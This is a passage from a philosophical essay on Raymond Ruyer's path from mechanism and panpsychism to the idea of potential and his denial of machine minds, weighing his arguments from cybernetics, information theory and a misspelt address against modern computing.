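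Later biology has badly weakened the embryo argument. Almost every cell of an early embryo contains a complete copy of the animal's DNA, so half an embryo does not have half the instructions. Generations do not have to be nested inside one another, because cells copy the DNA each time they divide. Frog tissue grafted onto a newt grows suckers because it has frog genes. Ruyer was right that there is no small picture of the adult, in DNA or anywhere else. But genes that switch one another on and off, together with chemical signals whose strength varies across the embryo, can produce a complex body from a much simpler start and correct some damage along the way. These causes are all present in the egg and its surroundings, and they act step by step.

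Carbou claims that no advance in biology has invalidated Ruyer's ideas, and cites the biologist Stephen Jay Gould on the "latent capacities" of genetic systems. An actualist can accept such capacities, since they are in the genes. Reynolds and Roffe more cautiously suggest that biology may be entering a "post-genomic" period, with less emphasis on genes alone, and that this makes it worth revisiting thinkers who looked for a path between mechanism and vitalism. This shift may support Ruyer's criticism of the idea that genes are a blueprint, but it gives little support to his idea of potential, because the chemical marks that affect how cells use their genes are as much in space as the genes are.

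### What changed Ruyer's mind

Ruyer wrote *Éléments de psycho-biologie* during his five years as a prisoner of war in Oflag XVII A, a camp for French officers in Austria. The prisoners ran a university there, where Étienne Wolff, who studied how malformed embryos develop, taught embryology. The obvious explanation for Ruyer's change of view is that Wolff converted him, and Odi Philosophy dates Ruyer's psychobiological outlook to the camp.

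Ruyer's change of view probably began before Wolff's lessons. Fruteau de Laclos points out that Ruyer had already announced the subject of the 1946 book in his 1938 lecture, and that the 1939 article contains nearly all the arguments for potential. He thinks the change was almost complete before the war and that Wolff's lessons only finished it. In a recollection quoted by Carbou, Ruyer says that around 1934 he saw the possibility of a philosophy of life that would be neither vitalist nor mechanist. But the move from "as if" in 1939 to a plain assertion in 1946 is significant, and Ruyer made it in the years when he was learning about embryos from Wolff, an expert. Wolff probably gave him confidence and examples, though not the idea.

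Ruyer took the earlier step, to panpsychism, through the visual field and not through biology. Berger (2017) argues that working within the mechanism of the *Esquisse* gave him the occasion to find the "great natural way". In an earlier thesis, *Ruyer et la nature humaine* (2015), Berger had placed him in this tradition and denied that he was only an interpreter of embryology and quantum physics. Berger's reading fits the *Esquisse* well, since Ruyer had already placed the mind in space among other things. If he then took the visual field to be just as it appears, he had at least one structure in space that is conscious in itself. Because he had ruled out dualism, he had no principled reason to stop at one.

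Berger and Fruteau de Laclos therefore explain different things, and both can be right. Mechanism led Ruyer to panpsychism, and the embryo then led him to the idea of potential. Fruteau de Laclos notes that Ruyer had already classed the smallest particles with the psychological in 1938. Once Ruyer concluded from living things that the psychological involves potential, he had to say the same of particles, and from 1939 he then looked for confirmation in the work of the physicist Louis de Broglie.

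### Objections to the new view

The Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget criticised the *Éléments* in 1965 in a book on the illusions of philosophy. He acknowledged that Ruyer was well informed about science but rejected his use of potential, purpose and mind to explain scientific facts. Piaget held that philosophers can suggest hypotheses, but only experiment or formal deduction can turn them into knowledge. Ruyer replied in the *Lettre à Jean Piaget du 16 oct. 1965*, which the journal *Philosophie* published in 2021.

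In his 1966 paper on reading, Ruyer also argues that biologists "read" organisms as well as observe them. They speak of functions, deficits and anomalies, and would think something was wrong with an animal whose eyes lay under opaque skin. Ruyer takes this to show that norms are really present in living things. Piaget could reply that such language is useful and that natural selection explains why organs have functions. The larger problem is that potential seems to fit any result. When a divided embryo makes two animals, Ruyer says that the theme is available to both halves. When an older embryo can no longer do this, he says that its activity has distributed itself among specialised parts. He does not say what finding would show that potential was absent.

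Cavedagna and Poccia object for a different reason. They think Ruyer's early view is less human-centred than the one that replaced it. In the *Esquisse* a person is one structure among others, and nothing in nature lacks anything. The later Ruyer starts with human consciousness, memory and freedom and extends them to other beings in weaker forms, so that an amoeba is defined by what it lacks compared with a person. Sauvagnargues, by contrast, praises the later Ruyer for his hostility to human exceptionalism, because he separates subjectivity from human subjects and consciousness from brains. She objects that potential rules over matter much as the soul used to rule over the body, and the word "colonisation" in the 1938 lecture supports her objection.

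Cavedagna and Poccia are right that Ruyer's method begins with a human being looking at things. But the contrast with 1930 is less sharp than they suggest, because he had already used human sensation as evidence against isolated points of matter. He also admits in the 1966 paper that people's field of consciousness often gives a false unity to mere heaps, and that they have "read" the sky as a clock, a lyre and a society of gods.

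## From the early view to the denial that machines can have minds

Ruyer thought people also read too much into machines. In the 1966 paper, he says that a poem composed by a machine seems expressive only because somebody reads it, and that the reader is its real author. He had set out his reasons in *La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information* ("Cybernetics and the origin of information", 1954), which he revised for a second edition in the late 1960s.

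The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, with his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. Its central idea is negative feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from a target and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In 1943 Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow had argued that feedback explains purposeful behaviour in general. According to *Le servo-mécanisme et l'amibe* (Claparède-Petitpierre, 2023), they thought this made the idea of intention obsolete.

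Gagnon counts Ruyer and Gilbert Simondon, a younger philosopher of technology, as almost the only French philosophers who read the founding works of cybernetics closely when they appeared. Ruyer accepted that cybernetic machines worked. Gagnon (2024) points out in *Ruyer and His Elements Towards a Metaphysics of Information's Origination* that Ruyer describes, near the start of the 1954 book (p. 3), a device that avoids a post in its path far better than a person does. He wanted to know where the information in such machines comes from.

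### Where information comes from

Wiener had admitted that no operation on a message can increase the information it carries from its source. Ruyer turned this into a principle of the conservation of information, which the blog essay *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence* quotes from the 2024 English translation (pp. 5–7). A computer's output never contains more information than its input, just as a simple machine, such as a lever, helps a person lift a heavy stone but supplies none of the work. A telephone likewise carries a voice without supplying any of the words. Static on the line will not turn into a message, just as water molecules will not push a boat across the ocean by happening to hit its stern harder than its bow. Ruyer argues that if the people on the telephone were also machines that could not create information, we could not understand how anyone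 ever sent a message.

Ruyer concludes that a chain of machines must begin with something that is not a machine. He says a speaker starts with a theme, a vague sense of what they want to say, and then finds the words for it. He adds that "the 'I' is not an absolute origin" (p. 5), since speakers draw on themes that they did not invent. A listener also has to understand the words. As Gagnon explains the telephone example, the electrical signal contains no information without a conscious person at each end.

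The conservation principle is sound if "information" means what the American engineer Claude Shannon meant by it in 1948. In his theory, a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so one of eight equally likely messages carries three bits. If a source X sends a signal Y to a machine, and the machine turns Y into Z using nothing else that depends on X, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does, or in symbols, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

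Shannon's measure ignores meaning. A random string of letters carries more bits than a sentence of the same length, because the sentence is more predictable. Ruyer knew this, and Gagnon reports that he criticised cybernetics for having only improbability to account for novelty. He therefore cannot use a theorem about bits to prove that machines do not originate meaning. The theorem also applies to brains. A mathematician who deduces a result from axioms adds no bits to the axioms, and a chess program that finds a move nobody had thought of adds none to the rules. If the mathematician has still originated something, bits do not measure it, and Ruyer needs another reason to deny that the program has done the same.

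Some of Ruyer's contemporaries objected to making information depend on human consciousness at all. Gagnon mentions the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who in lectures of 1957–58 criticised Ruyer for misunderstanding what information theory is about. François Bonsack made a related criticism at a conference in 1965, and Gagnon partly agrees with it. In the first edition, Ruyer had written that the information in the early universe's organisation had no significance for how the universe was organised later. This seems to imply that the world cannot sustain order unless a human being imparts it, which is an odd view for a panpsychist. Ruyer dropped the passage from the second edition. An automatic weather station is a simpler counterexample, since it reports temperatures that nobody entered into it. Ruyer could rightly reply that an engineer chose the scale and a forecaster reads the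 figures, but the information about the temperature still comes from the air.

His other argument concerns goals. Ruyer agreed with the American behaviourist John B. Watson that mind is behaviour and nothing else, but he denied that machines behave. According to Gagnon, he held that a machine follows a plan that exists only in its builder's mind, whereas even an amoeba improvises. In *L'animal, l'homme, la fonction symbolique* (1964) he called what machines do "functioning". Claparède-Petitpierre illustrates the difference with a tap on the knee, which produces a fixed reflex, and a kick, which makes a dog run away. A fleeing animal may run, jump, swim or crawl, and these movements share only the aim of escaping. Ruyer also cites insects that lose several legs and immediately coordinate the rest in a completely new way.

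If someone answers that a machine can select good results from random ones, Ruyer asks who built the selector. In Conrad's version of the argument, a monkey at a typewriter could produce the works of Victor Hugo only if somebody set aside the right pages. A machine could do the sorting, but somebody must have made that machine. This shows where the machine's goal came from, but not whether the machine now has a goal of its own. People, for example, inherit hunger from their ancestors, but the hunger is still theirs. Ruyer therefore needs a difference between organisms and machines that doesn't depend on their origins, and he finds it in how their parts are held together.

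### What Ruyer kept from 1930 and what he dropped

Ruyer's belief in a conscious automaton had rested on two premises. The first was that a mind is in space, in a brain, with no soul added. The second was that the links that hold a brain together are part of its arrangement, which science can in principle describe completely.

Ruyer kept the first premise. In a 1957 lecture that Gagnon (2016) quotes in *Ruyer, la pensée de l'espace et la métaphore fondatrice de la connaissance*, he called his position "materialism if you like", then corrected this to "spatialism" and to a "generalised and total" behaviourism. He still denied that a person has an inner self or soul that holds their true identity. So when he denied that computers have minds, he did not mean that they lack a soul that people have.

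Ruyer dropped the second premise. By 1946 he thought that the arrangement scientists observe is only a symptom of a thing's real links, and that living things also depend on potential. Gagnon explains that the cyberneticists were still actualists, who assumed that the one level of reality open to inspection was enough to describe any behaviour. They treated memory as a set of stored patterns spread out in space, which a machine can have as easily as a brain. Ruyer had held much the same view in the *Esquisse*, where he described an idea as a structure in a brain.

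Ruyer also reversed his view of novelty. In 1930 he held that new forms arise when existing structures meet and modify one another, and he set aside the law that disorder tends to increase. In 1954 he denied that chance encounters could produce a message, and he used that law against his opponents. According to Gagnon, he found it implausible that physical things subject to increasing disorder should suddenly escape it when they invent or understand something.

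Wiener's answer was that organisms are open systems, which build up order inside themselves by exporting disorder, as a refrigerator does. According to *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*, Ruyer accepted the physics but thought it explained only the repetitive order of a crystal, and not the order of an organism, whose parts differ and depend on one another. The essay considers natural selection as an explanation of this second kind of order, and replies that selection can only sort among things that already strive. But molecules that copy themselves with occasional errors also undergo selection, and nobody has to suppose that they want anything. (Ruyer, as a panpsychist, would suppose it anyway.)

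These changes explain why he stopped believing in the conscious automaton. A machine that reproduced every connection between nerve cells as a connection between switches would have only step-by-step links. It would lack the links that, in his later view, make a brain present to itself as a whole.

### The rebuilt brain and the mixed automaton

Ruyer's denial has a limit. Gagnon reports that, in Ruyer's 1937 view, anyone who rebuilt all the links of a living brain would produce a conscious being. In his other 2016 article, Gagnon finds the same claim in Ruyer's articles of the 1930s and 1940s, but adds the phrase "par impossible", meaning that this could not actually happen. The 1930 claim therefore survived almost unchanged, but "link" came to mean something that cannot be copied by arranging parts correctly.

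It is less clear whether Ruyer still believed this once he had introduced potential, which is not in space. Gagnon cites Laurent Meslet, another Ruyer scholar, who thinks that Ruyer never gave the position up and never explained this world by a second one. Ruyer himself said in 1957 that he had not changed his mind about metaphysics, and in 1963 that he had. Meslet's reading is hard to reconcile with themes that exist outside space and time. But even if such themes exist, a rebuilt brain could be conscious. When Spemann divided a newt's egg, the theme of the whole animal was available to both halves, so a brain's theme should also be available to an exact copy of that brain. To deny this, Ruyer would have to say that a theme is available only to material with the right history.

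Ruyer counts molecules as true forms, and a molecule of urea made in a flask is the same as one made in a liver. The chemist mixes the ingredients, but the atoms bond by themselves. So a man-made thing can be a true form. For Ruyer, a machine is not one because somebody has put its parts next to one another and they do nothing to hold themselves together as a whole.

In the 1964 book, Ruyer draws the line in about the same place. In a note that Claparède-Petitpierre quotes (p. 68), he says that no one can make consciousness arise from a machine, while a single living cell can inform itself and improvise. But he also discusses a "mixed automaton", a conscious living network with auxiliary machines attached, and says that a human being is very nearly one (pp. 64–66). Bone and fat cells have lost their consciousness and serve as equipment, while the cortex can still improvise, like a colony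 of amoebas. Tools can also become part of this system, as with the practised violinist, who has a "cortical violin" made of skills instead of wood and glue.

On these premises, a robot controlled by living nerve cells could have a mind, although its motors and cameras would not be conscious. So could a brain grown in a laboratory. The later Ruyer therefore denies minds to machines assembled from inert parts, but not to every artefact.

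### The misspelt address

In the 1966 paper, Ruyer tries to show the difference between a mind and a machine with an example from the post office. A postman who sees "Meurte-et-Moselle" on an envelope reads it without hesitation as Meurthe-et-Moselle, a French department, although the *h* is missing. A reading machine, Ruyer says, checks each word against the words in its memory and rejects any that does not match. He compares a translating machine to the lock of a safe, which opens only if the whole sequence of letters is right. Someone might say for fun that a lock recognises its key, but would not mean it literally.

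Ruyer thought the postman could correct the word because its letters, though distinct, are present together in his field of consciousness, so he can judge each one in the light of the whole. In a lock, by contrast, each part only blocks or lets pass. Ruyer's second example comes from an intelligence test that asks people to underline the word that is not a make of car among ROFD, TROENCI, CAMIS, GERSIN and IATF. He says he sees FORD in ROFD straight away, without trial and error.

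Machines now routinely read misspelt words. Phones correct them as people type, and large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, usually interpret misspelt questions correctly. Ruyer's claim was already doubtful in 1966. Two years earlier Fred Damerau, who worked at IBM, had published a method for correcting words with a single error. The program checks whether adding, removing or changing one letter, or swapping two adjacent letters, would turn the unknown word into one on its list. "Meurte" becomes "Meurthe" with one added letter. Scrambled words are even easier, since a program can match them by putting the letters of each word in alphabetical order, so that ROFD and FORD both become DFOR. Gagnon notes that the introduction to the 2024 translation of the cybernetics book also acknowledges that some of its arguments have inevitably dated in an age of deep learning.

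Ruyer could reply that a spelling corrector is still a lock, though one that accepts slightly damaged keys. The same goes for a language model. It interprets each word in the light of many others, which sounds like reading the part through the whole, but the chip does this with switches that respond only to the signals reaching them. This reply preserves his claim that the machine is not conscious. But if step-by-step processes can correct an address, the task does not require a unified field, so the postman's success is no evidence that he is conscious. Ruyer would have to rely on how the envelope looks to the postman, with all its letters there at once, which is the argument from the visual field again, with no added support from the spelling.

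The argument about meaning has lasted better. *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence* calls the language model "a magnificent relay". It grants that these models produce new patterns but denies that they originate meaning, since people wrote the texts they learned from. It adds that models deteriorate when developers train them on text produced by other models. But chess programs that learn only from games against themselves improve, because the rules determine which moves worked. Ruyer's best answer would be that people invented chess and care who wins, whereas the program, though its moves are its own, has no stake in the result.

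### Objections from function and from matter

A functionalist will object that absolute survey has no outward test. If two systems respond identically to everything and their internal states play the same roles, no experiment can show that one is present to itself and the other is not. The British anthropologist Gregory Bateson, whom Claparède-Petitpierre sets against Ruyer, was content to study mind from outside. He regarded mind as the whole circuit through which differences produce responses, and that circuit can include tools and computers as well as brains. Claparède-Petitpierre thinks the two philosophies are compatible, because Bateson describes mind objectively and Ruyer describes it as someone experiences it. But he also says that, judged by behaviour, Ruyer's conscious self is one possible kind of self-regulating machine, and in saying so he concedes most of the functionalist's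 point.

Ruyer can answer that everyone faces the lack of an outward test, since nobody observes another person's pain, and that we know at least one conscious field from within. In 1966 he remarked, in a passage Conrad quotes, that nobody seriously believes "conscious man is a robot", though everybody accepts unlimited automatism as an explanation of man. This is a good reason to believe in consciousness, but it does not tell us which other things have it.

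Ruyer relied on outward signs for that after all, such as the amoeba's improvisation and the injured insect's new way of walking. He was also impressed by the American psychologist Karl Lashley's finding that when part of a rat's cortex was damaged, another part could gradually take over. But walking robots can now find a new gait after losing a leg, and artificial neural networks can relearn a task after losing some of their units. If such flexibility is evidence of survey, then there is a little evidence that some machines have it. If it is not, Ruyer has much less reason to think that an amoeba is conscious. He could still appeal to the kinship between an amoeba's living matter and ours, which is a reasonable basis for a guess but doesn't show that other matter cannot be conscious.

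Simondon's work raises a different difficulty, about whether machines are aggregates at all. According to Gagnon, his 1959 reply to Ruyer mostly concerns the limits of technical progress. But it also uses an idea from his book of the previous year, "concretisation", the process by which a technical object becomes more integrated as it develops. In an early engine each part has one job, whereas in a later one the fins that cool a cylinder also stiffen it, so the parts depend on one another much more closely. A mature machine is therefore not an aggregate like a cloud or a pile of sand. Ruyer could accept this and reply that the engineer still produced the integration and the engine does nothing to maintain it. Simondon would not have claimed that the engine has a mind, either. He thought that people and machines form a system together, which is close to Ruyer's mixed automaton.

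Ruyer's own panpsychism creates the most serious problem for his denial of machine minds. A computer consists of molecules and crystals, and he thinks that molecules are true forms with a rudimentary consciousness. He replies that the consciousness of the parts does not combine into a consciousness of the whole. In the 1946 book he compared aggregates to limestone formed from the shells of countless molluscs. The molluscs were all alive, but the limestone as a whole obeys ordinary physical laws and is not an animal.

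But then he has to explain why the cells of a brain do add up. He could say that a brain is never assembled, because all its cells descend from a single egg. This is hard to maintain given his 1964 book, which says that the cortex resembles a colony of *Dictyostelium*. These amoebas live separately and crawl together when food runs out, guided by a chemical signal that each cell passes on to its neighbours. If a colony that forms step by step out of separate individuals can be a true form, then neither common descent nor the way the parts came together determines whether something is a true form.

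Ruyer's remaining option is to say that the right kind of link exists between living cells but not between the parts of a computer. In the 1966 paper he says that an organism, despite its size, has the kind of unity found in microphysics, the physics of atoms and particles. Yet in 1970, as Gagnon notes, he conceded that some bonds are real even in heaps. Engineers can also produce microphysical unity on a large scale in a superconducting circuit, where enormous numbers of electrons share a single quantum state across a visible piece of metal. If a mind needs that kind of unity, a machine could have more of it than a brain does.
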